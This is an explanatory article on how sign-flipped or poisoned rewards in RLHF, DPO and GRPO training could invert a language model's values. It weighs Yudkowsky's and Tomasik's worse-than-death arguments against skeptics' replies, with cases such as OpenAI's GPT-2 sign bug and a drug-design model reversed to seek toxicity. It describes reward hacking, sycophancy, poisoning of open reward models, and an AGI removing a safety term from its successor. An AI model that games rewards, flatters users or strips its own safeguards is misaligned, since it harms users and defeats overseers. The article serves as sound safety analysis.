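# How adversarial fine-tuning and corrupted rewards could invert an AI's values

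## How reward shapes a language model, and what it would mean to invert its values

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in several stages. In the later stages, they score the model's answers and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward. If a programming error, an attacker or a badly chosen measure makes harmful answers score higher than good ones, the same training pushes the model toward the behavior its developers meant to prevent. Some researchers expect this to produce a broken model that nobody would deploy, while others think it could produce a capable model that works against its users.

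### From predicting text to earning reward

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

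A pretrained model has absorbed bad conduct along with good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. They describe later training as selecting the wanted behaviour from the model's much wider knowledge and abilities. A corrupted reward works on the same knowledge and abilities.

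The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, usually with the same loss (the quantity that training reduces) as in pretraining. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. The model learns to imitate the answers it is given, but in this stage it never sees a bad answer marked as bad.

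Reinforcement learning adds that contrast. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. In this setting, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. When the reward comes from people's judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without human judgment and return 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In both cases, the reward channel is everything between the model's output and the number that trains it, including raters, labels, grader and code. If a fault anywhere in this channel changes the reward, training uses the wrong reward as if it were correct.

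### The training objective

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied to language models an objective that is still in general use. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives it in nearly the same form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

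Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The first term is the average reward over answers the policy itself writes. The second is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over those same answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows when the policy often writes things the reference model would hardly ever write. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

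Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three reasons. It keeps the answers varied, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are still reliable. In their style experiments, where labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy drift further, it received more reward but wrote less natural prose. Lambert describes over-optimized models that repeat text, suddenly switch languages, and produce mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

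The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ plain:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. $Z(x)$ only makes the results add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives a sound answer 99% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time, with rewards of plus one and minus one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the harmful share falls to about 0.02%. If a sign flip multiplies the rewards by minus one, the harmful share instead rises to about 36%, or to 97% with $\beta$ at 0.25. So the penalty limits how far a reversal goes but doesn't change its direction. It also confines the policy to answers the reference model could already give, since an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

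Lambert reports that most RLHF still used the KL penalty in 2026, but that many developers of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) removed it. Their runs were longer, their rewards were harder to exploit, and they wanted the policy free to explore.

### Where the reward comes from

People are poor at giving consistent scores on an absolute scale, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, but they are better at comparing answers. Developers therefore usually collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. They train a reward model on many such pairs, and it then scores millions of new answers without further human help. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token.

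The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the probability of that choice depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

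$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores strongly toward the correct order. The formula doesn't take into account what the answers mean, so if the label on every pair is swapped, the best-fitting scores are the original ones multiplied by minus one.

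Even honest labels are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. When judging sentiment and summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. A reward model has to learn which texts people prefer from data this noisy, which is one reason it is hard to predict how many wrong labels would reverse its preferences.

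Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so they could put the policy itself into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

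The policy now learns directly from the pairs, without any scoring of newly generated answers. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label. A wrong label therefore affects the policy directly, and it can gain weight as the policy learns the opposite preference from correctly labelled pairs. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both can fall, possibly in favour of answers that appear nowhere in the data. Training on reversed pairs therefore need not make the harmful answer in each pair common.

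Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a method for updating the policy once its answers have been rewarded. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler's team had used, that needs less computing power. PPO trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward for each prompt, and compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO instead has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Reversing the signs would make training favour the three wrong answers over the right one. If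 all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The reward may come from a reward model or from a program that checks answers, so a faulty checker can make a GRPO run go wrong even when no preference data is involved. GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH test. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF*, recent training pipelines often use group-based methods like this one.

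All of these methods depend on the differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore changes nothing, but multiplying every reward by minus one reverses which answers training favours, so a fault as small as a flipped sign could in principle have a large effect.

### What a corrupted reward could produce

A language model's "values" can mean a stable tendency to favour some kinds of answer over others across many situations. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings, awareness or intentions. In their work on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy and its reference model together imply a reward function, which can be calculated by comparing how likely each model makes an answer. But the calculation covers only the answers somebody has measured. Only experiments can show whether the tendency carries over to new situations, and much of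 the dispute about inversion is over this question.

A model has inverted values if it tends to pursue, across many situations, what training taught it to avoid. Three lesser outcomes are easy to confuse with inversion. The model may produce nonsense. It may become indifferent, writing as fluently as before but without favoring either good or bad answers. Or it may become unrestrained, no longer refusing harmful requests but showing no aim of its own to do harm.

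| Outcome | Fluency and ability | Response to an ordinary request | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Lost | Garbled or repetitive text | Garbled or repetitive text |
| Indifferent model | Largely intact | Sound and harmful answers, with no steady preference | Sometimes refuses, sometimes complies |
| Unrestrained model | Intact | Sound answer | Complies |
| Inverted values | Intact | Plausible but harmful answer that nobody asked for | Usually complies |

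Harmful requests, which safety tests usually use, are a poor way to recognize inversion because an unrestrained model complies with them too. Ordinary requests distinguish the two better. If someone asks how to treat a burn or wire a lamp, an unrestrained model gives good advice, while a model with inverted values gives advice that sounds right but would hurt the person who followed it.

Ignorance can look like inverted values, since a model whose training has damaged its medical knowledge will also give bad medical advice. Multiple-choice questions help distinguish the two. A model that has lost the knowledge should score near chance, about 25% with four options. A score far below chance means that something steers the model away from correct answers, which normally requires some knowledge of which answers are correct. The tests also have to cover subjects outside the corrupted training,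 because a bad habit confined to one subject doesn't amount to inverted values. Narrow training does sometimes lead to broad misconduct, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, drew several of these distinctions in a study of models they had deliberately trained on harmful preferences. They tested the models on areas of advice that the training had not covered, and ran a general benchmark to check whether the models had kept their abilities. For models that write text, they used another AI model to rate each answer for alignment and coherence, each on a scale up to 100. To exclude garbled text, they counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

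They also trained a comparison reward model on harmless data, where both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. Before this training, sound advice outscored harmful advice by 37 points on average; afterwards the gap was about 3. The model still scored the harmful answer higher in fewer than 10% of pairs. The average gap had shrunk without reversing, which is a reason to check which answer scores higher in each pair, as well as by how much.

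### Three routes to a corrupted reward

The simplest way to invert a model's values is by accident. Most training software minimizes a loss, so programmers who want to maximize reward put a minus sign in front of it, and one missing or extra sign trains the model to minimize reward instead. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while a model was training. The project interleaved label collection, reward model training and policy training, and a bug in any of them could spoil the whole run.

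Deliberate tampering is a second route. An attacker might place corrupted examples or labels in the training data, which is called poisoning, or might offer others a corrupted reward model. Puri and Prakash consider open reward models a plausible target because practitioners routinely download them from public collections and use them unmodified. An attacker who can alter only the data will usually control a small part of it, whereas a sign error affects every example. But an attacker can choose which examples to corrupt and can try to hide the damage.

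Rewards can also be flawed from the start, without tampering or a bug in the code. Lambert's textbook discusses an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model encouraged the idea. Lambert argues that preference data can reinforce this behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. Reward hacking is when a policy scores well by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task.

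In a milder case from the GPT‑2 project, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. Labelers in a hurry came to favour copied sentences because they were easy to check. After 60,000 comparisons, the model was copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for the posts and 84% for the news, while the researchers thought the human summaries were better. The reward model had learned what the labelers actually preferred, so a search for bugs or intruders would not have explained the result.

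## The view that an AI which knows what is good is one step from its opposite

To avoid harm reliably, a system must be able to recognize it. Some writers conclude that the better an AI represents human values, the closer it comes to an AI that works against them, since both need the same knowledge and differ only by a minus sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, developed this idea with future AI agents in mind, which would plan toward outcomes and be far more capable than the systems of the time. They describe such an agent's aims with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent does whatever it expects to lead to the highest number.

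### Separation from hyperexistential risk

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, should be far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. He defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of any outcome worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal unrelated to human welfare.

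Two AI designs are neighbors if a small change would turn one into the other. Let $V$ be an exact utility function for human values. An AGI that maximizes $V$ has a neighbor that maximizes $-V$, and this neighbor plans and understands people just as well, including what they dread most. Computers usually store the sign of a number in a single bit, and Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray flipping the sign in a system so badly designed that one wrong bit could have enormous consequences. A paperclip maximizer has no such neighbor. If its sign flipped, it would try to get rid of paperclips, which might still kill everyone but would give it no reason to torment anybody.

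Yudkowsky also describes a danger that can arise without any malfunction. The most effective way to extort an AGI that cares about $V$ is to threaten it with the outcome $V$ ranks lowest. Unless its designers have made the AGI immune to extortion, its concern for people gives others a reason to prepare to do the worst possible thing to those people.

Yudkowsky doesn't argue that either event is likely. He thinks most simple goals would lead an AGI to kill everyone, and only a narrow range would lead to something worse than death, so it would take bad luck to end up there. But those outcomes are bad enough that he wants to avoid even tiny probabilities of them, and because the range is narrow, designers can stay well away from it. He sees no such option for ordinary extinction, since anything powerful enough to save the world is already close to something that could destroy it. He compares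 this with a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17, which is very close in design to one that gives −34. Engineers live with that by preventing the errors that would turn one into the other, and he thinks this is plausibly the best anyone can do about extinction.

### The decoy and why it fails

An obvious precaution is to give a reversed AGI something harmless to pursue. Yudkowsky considers a utility function $U = V + W$, where $W$ assigns an enormous penalty to something nobody cares about, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string on it. If the sign of $U$ flips, the AGI should fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to produce the paper rather than to harm people.

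Some invented values show how the decoy is meant to work:

| Outcome | $V$ | $W$ | $U=V+W$ | $-U$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies quickly; paperclips everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone lives in torment | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone dies quickly; decoy paper everywhere | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |

An AGI that maximizes $-V$ chooses torment, but one that maximizes $-U$ chooses the paper, because the paper scores 10,000 and torment scores only 1,000. If the sign is correct, the AGI chooses flourishing with or without the decoy.

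Yudkowsky objects that a capable AGI may redesign itself or build a successor, and would then have a reason to leave $W$ out. Nobody would fill the universe with the paper that $W$ penalizes except through a fault or a threat that exploits $W$. By the AGI's own standard, the safest way to prevent that outcome is therefore to build a successor that doesn't know about the paper.

The table makes this exact. Suppose that a successor has a probability $p$ of a sign flip and otherwise brings about flourishing. The present AGI judges both designs by $U$, since that is what it cares about:

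$$\text{successor with } W:\quad 100(1-p)-10{,}000p = 100-10{,}100p$$

$$\text{successor without } W:\quad 100(1-p)-1{,}000p = 100-1{,}100p$$

The successor without $W$ scores $9{,}000p$ higher, however small $p$ is. If that successor's sign flips, people are tormented, but $U$ counts torment as less bad than the paper. Choosing other numbers doesn't help, because the decoy attracts a reversed AGI only if $U$ ranks it below torment, and that same ranking makes a working AGI prefer to risk torment. Yudkowsky calls such a utility function reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent with it would choose not to pass it on.

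Yudkowsky's "patch to the patch" is to have $W$ penalize something that people don't otherwise care about and that would happen at least once even without a fault or threat. The AGI then has an ordinary reason to keep $W$, because a successor without it would let these events happen. Yudkowsky notes that the penalty must be small enough for the AGI to spend only a little effort on preventing them. In the example, the penalties for the events such a successor would allow must also total more than $9{,}000p$, or the AGI will still delete $W$. With $p$ at one in a million, that is only 0.009 points, which leaves some room between the two limits. But the designers would have to set the penalty correctly without knowing $p$, and a universe full of these events would still have to score below torment.

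### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AGI the dangerous information. He has in mind a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs for its operators and has no complete account of human values. It would avoid large effects on the world that its operators had not approved. Flipping the sign of its utility function might make it destructive, but the function would contain nothing that identifies a fate worse than death.

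This rules out the popular proposal to have an early AGI learn everything people value and then act on it. A system with enough information to find the best outcomes under $V$ can also find the worst. Yudkowsky allows that learning from labeled examples might be safer if the labelers gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". The AGI would learn to avoid all of these outcomes without learning which ones people fear most. He adds that a simple error might still lead such a system to the true $V$.

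Two readers raise serious difficulties in comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same article. One doubts that a system can learn what people value without learning what they don't, since values are mostly comparisons. To learn whether someone values being free of pain, the system has to compare that with being in pain. The other points out that an AGI which can't tell death from something worse won't choose death when those are the only two options, and would refuse a severely ill person who was begging to die.

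The difficulty about comparisons also applies to language models. When both answers in a preference pair are bad, a rater still has to say which is worse, and giving everything terrible the same label would discard those judgments. Pretraining on much of the web also exposes a model to descriptions of torture, whether or not anyone labels an example of it. Developers could still leave the worst outcomes out of the reward, but that would not remove what the model had already learned about them.

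### Opposite values, identical behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't distinguish a system that pursues $V$ from one that pursues $-V$. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Because people make systematic mistakes, the AI has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward into actions. The person's behavior is then $p(R)$.

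For any planner $p$ they define a negative planner, $-p$, which does with each reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Giving the negative planner the negative reward makes the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R)$$

Take a pharmacist who can hand over either the right dose of a medicine or the wrong one, and who always hands over the right one. Two explanations fit equally well:

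| Explanation | Reward for right dose | Reward for wrong dose | How the pharmacist chooses | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Rational, wants patients well | +1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward | Right dose |
| Anti-rational, wants patients harmed | −1 | +1 | Takes the lower reward | Right dose |

Ten thousand more prescriptions would not help decide between the rational and anti-rational explanations. Suppose an AI adopts the reward it has inferred and pursues it competently. It hands over the right dose if it settled on the rational explanation, and the wrong dose if it settled on the anti-rational one. By the pharmacist's real values, the wrong dose loses two points, the most the AI could lose on a choice with rewards between −1 and +1.

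A preference for simplicity can't reliably choose between the two explanations, even though the anti-rational one sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Converting one explanation into the other takes only a pair of negations, which add a small, fixed amount of code. Some useless explanations may be simpler than either. For example, the pharmacist might have no preferences and merely follow a rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that any sensible account of a real person is more complicated than this, because it has to describe that person's biases in detail. They conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

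The Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models makes an assumption of this kind, that raters tend to choose the answer they value more. Raters who wanted the opposite and consistently chose against their own wishes would produce the same labels. Hardly anyone behaves like that, so the theorem gives little reason to expect reward models to come out reversed. It does give Yudkowsky's position some limited support, because an agent with a negative planner and a negative reward would behave perfectly in every test until something changed one sign but not the other. We therefore can't tell from a record of good behavior how many sign changes would produce the opposite behavior.

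### Why a near miss might be worse than a wide one

If a reversal is so harmful because the AI knows human values, an AI built with no regard for those values might be safer in one respect than one that almost shares them. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls the second case a near miss. A paperclip maximizer would probably have little use for living minds, whereas an AI that cares about minds but gets something wrong might create enormous numbers of them and make them suffer.

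Tomasik gives two examples. In "SignFlip", an AGI has a perfect representation of human values but minimizes them because of an error like the one Yudkowsky describes. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of happiness is slightly off and the creatures turn out to have severe mental illness. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in MisconfiguredMinds, because the AGI isn't trying to cause it. He considers this scenario perhaps slightly more realistic, and hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. He notes that error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and that separate teams could specify the same values independently to catch human mistakes.

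SignFlip implies that careful work makes things worse, because specifying human values more precisely lets the AGI violate them more precisely. Tomasik's rough calculation assumes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AGI that opposes suffering can at best remove that millionth, while a reversed one would produce the maximum. If $q$ is the probability of a reversal, expected suffering, as a fraction of the maximum, is at least $q$ with an AGI given the goal of opposing suffering and $10^{-6}$ without it. Giving the AGI this goal therefore does more harm than good whenever $q$ is above one in a million. Someone who wants more of a thing that is now rare has much less to fear from a reversal. Most futures contain few paperclips compared with what is possible, so an AGI that turned against paperclips would have few to remove.

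The figure of one millionth is only illustrative, and Tomasik has no settled view on whether concern about suffering does more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the reversed AGI remains fully competent. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue on broader grounds for taking the worst outcomes seriously. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, they consider the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale comparable to extinction risk in both severity and probability.

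Tomasik argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend, could raise the near-miss risk. With no such research the risk is about zero, because nobody is aiming at human values. It is also zero with perfect research, and it peaks somewhere in between. More research raises the risk before the peak and lowers it after, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know which side the field is on. He suggests working specifically on near misses, including Yudkowsky's principle, instead of trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

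He also doubts that near misses are worse overall. A paperclip maximizer might simulate minds in agony if that helped with its calculations, and its goals would give it no reason not to. The AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the most extreme pain.

Tomasik's best everyday example is an email. During Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, an aide asked the IT staff whether a security warning sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, was real. The warning was an attack, but the staff member who replied called it "a legitimate email". He said he had meant to write "illegitimate". The attackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. The actual reply was dangerous because everything except one word was competent and believable.

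### A drug-design program with its penalty reversed

In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported the results of deliberately reversing part of a working AI system. It had been invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about how others might misuse AI for drug discovery. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, came up with the idea. The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally penalizing those it predicts to be toxic. For the exercise, the company made the software reward toxicity instead, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

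Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that within six hours the program had generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for predicted toxicity. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those weapons. Nobody made any of the molecules. Ekins, Urbina and their co-authors wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve health and had been naive about how others might misuse their work.

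The exercise is good evidence for one part of the argument, because the company's knowledge of how to avoid toxicity worked just as well for seeking it out. Reversing the penalty didn't make the program produce nonsense. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes generators of this kind as indifferent to the sign of what they optimize. It limits the finding to how easily people could redirect the program and how much it then produced. Without laboratory tests, nobody knows how many of the 40,000 candidates are as toxic as predicted. Some may have scored highly only because the software overestimated their toxicity, since a search for extreme scores also tends to find a predictor's mistakes.

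The molecule generator experiment is much weaker evidence about agents, because the generator has no plans and cannot act. It proposes candidates, and a person would still have to choose one and have it made. The researchers also deliberately reversed only the toxicity penalty, a separate and well-understood term in the score, whereas Yudkowsky's cosmic ray reverses everything the system values. Reversing the whole score would also have penalized the qualities that normally make a molecule worth proposing. The danger from an agent would depend largely on which of its values changed sign. An agent that stopped caring about accuracy or finishing a job, as well as about people, might not be very dangerous.

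### How far the argument fits a language model

After training, whatever a language model has learned about good and bad is spread across billions of numbers, and flipping any single bit would not reverse it. No programmer has written $V$ in a line of the model's code. The closest thing to such a line is the reward used in training, whose sign was flipped by accident in OpenAI's 2019 bug.

In 2025, research on emergent misalignment suggested that training might reverse many of an AI's values at once. After researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that such a model has "a central good-evil discriminator and you just retrained it to be evil". Soligo (2025) later reported that models trained on different kinds of bad examples had learned very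 similar internal directions, and that removing such a direction made the models behave well again.

Yudkowsky called this result possibly the best AI news of the year so far, even though it seems to confirm the 2017 principle. If good qualities are tied together inside a model, training it to be good in one respect should help with others, and developers may be able to get more use out of AI before it becomes dangerous. He acknowledged that the same connection could make a model that went wrong in one respect turn bad in general.

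Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the question on the companion website to their later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they doubt that the "goodness" a model has learned is real goodness. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, and that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one particular concept.

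Their reasons for doubting that training can make a superintelligence good are equally reasons to doubt that it can make one precisely evil. Reversing a rough idea of goodness gives a rough idea of evil, and Mowshowitz observed that the misaligned models did whatever seemed most obviously wicked, without any strategy. By Tomasik's reasoning, a reversal does the most damage when the values were specified exactly. The danger Yudkowsky described in 2017 therefore applies mainly to a system that represents human values far more accurately than present models seem to, and that consistently acts on them.

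## The view that a reversed signal breaks a model or is caught early

OpenAI's 2019 sign bug gave people worried about reversed values a real case to argue over. GPT-2 kept writing fluently but soon produced only sexually explicit text, which the project's labelers had instructions to rate very low. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* retells this as a typo that created an evil AI. In 2020, Anirandis, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether such a bug could one day cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, the worse-than-death outcome that Yudkowsky wanted designers to stay well away from.

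Several people replied that this was extremely unlikely. They expected a system with a reversed goal either to learn nothing useful or to go wrong so early and so visibly that its developers would switch it off. One of them fully expected programmers to flip a sign again, and doubted only that it would have a large effect on the world. It helps to split the probability of a catastrophe into three parts:

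$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{flip})\times P(\text{capable}\mid\text{flip})\times P(\text{not stopped}\mid\text{flip, capable})$$

OpenAI's bug suggests that the probability of a flip isn't tiny. Skeptics mostly argue that a reversed system wouldn't become capable, or that someone would stop it in time.

### Learning nothing from a reversed goal

The commenter who expected more sign flips had often trained systems on the negative of the intended objective. Those systems usually failed to learn at all.

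Suppose a program earns 1 for getting out of a maze and 0 otherwise, and that moving at random succeeds once in a thousand tries. With the correct sign, each success makes the next one more likely, and the average reward can climb from 0.001 to nearly 1. With the sign flipped, the average starts at −0.001 and can rise only to 0, which the program reaches by walking into a corner and staying there. Each accidental escape makes the next one less likely, so soon every try earns 0 and the program has nothing left to learn from, even though it hasn't learned the maze's layout.

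Reversing the loss in pretraining would be just as unproductive. A language model trained to predict as badly as possible can put nearly all its probability on one rare token, whatever the text. This prediction is almost always wrong and requires no knowledge of language.

The argument is weaker for tasks where failing takes skill. If a chess program learns by playing against itself and someone reverses the reward, both sides try to lose, and forcing the other side to win is hard. But most tasks are more like the maze, with far more ways to fail than to succeed.

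### Everything right except one sign

Another commenter argued that a reversed AGI would bring about what people most dread only if it had a correct description of what they value and was very good at pursuing goals. If the description were wrong, the AGI might just use people as fuel and building material. So nearly everything about the system would have to work except one plus or minus sign, which researchers already know to watch. The commenter put the probability of this near zero, except for AI built along human lines, such as uploaded brains that had gone through a harsh process of selection.

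A complex system also contains many plus and minus signs, and most of them don't stand for good and bad. One participant compared this with the software that ranks comments on a website. Reversing the order of the list puts the worst-rated comments at the top, but reversing the effect of an upvote brings up comments that nobody has voted on, which is an odd result but not the opposite of the intended one. Similarly, if someone flipped the sign of an AI's bonus for exploring, the AI would lose reward for trying new strategies and might never become very capable.

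Anirandis replied that a partial flip could also be worse than a complete one. Yudkowsky's decoy is a worthless paper with a penalty attached, so that a reversed AGI should pursue it instead of torment. This works only if the flip also reverses the penalty. If the flip reverses only the human values, the AGI still avoids the paper and pursues torment.

Anirandis also passed on a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behavior can't distinguish opposite values. Let $U$ be a utility function with values from 0 to 1, and let $X$ be a trivial feature of the world that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1. The agent's goal is the product $XU$, which it maximizes by setting $X$ to 1 and making $U$ as high as possible. If the goal is reversed and the agent minimizes $XU$, it sets $X$ to −1 and still makes $U$ as high as possible, so people get the same good outcome.

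The trick depends on $U$ never falling below zero. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so developers would have to choose one. The trick also doesn't protect against an error inside $U$ that reverses one of the things $U$ is supposed to measure.

The claim that everything else must be right is less reassuring when a team changes one line of a system that already works, because that team starts with everything right. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a team building an AGI for the first time got everything right except a sign, but OpenAI's bug arose during a rewrite of existing code.

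### The lowest score and the worst text

OpenAI called GPT-2's explicit text "maximally bad output". A LessWrong commenter objected that it was nowhere near maximally bad, which is correct by any ordinary standard. The model had learned to produce the text that the reward scored lowest, and explicit text scored lowest because labelers had been told to rate it low.

A reversed policy is trained to minimize its reward, but the lowest-scoring text need not be anything people find terrible. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. Those comparisons don't determine its scores for very different text, where its errors can be large. Minimizing the score therefore favors text that the model rates too low.

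Suppose people would rate a cruel but fluent text at −5 and a string of gibberish at −1, since gibberish is useless but harmless. Suppose also that the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on cruel texts, which were in its training data, and 3 on gibberish, which was not. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest score will be about −8.2 among 1,000 cruel texts and about −15.6 among a million strings of gibberish, so a search for the lowest score across all of them will end in gibberish.

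The KL penalty can overturn this result. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score 7.4 points lower makes the gibberish about $10^{32}$ times more likely relative to the cruel text than it was in the reference model. But if gibberish is typically 1,000 times less likely per token than fluent writing, a 100-token string of it starts out $10^{300}$ times less likely, so the reversed policy writes the cruel text. The penalty keeps the policy near familiar text, where a low score does mean that people dislike the text.

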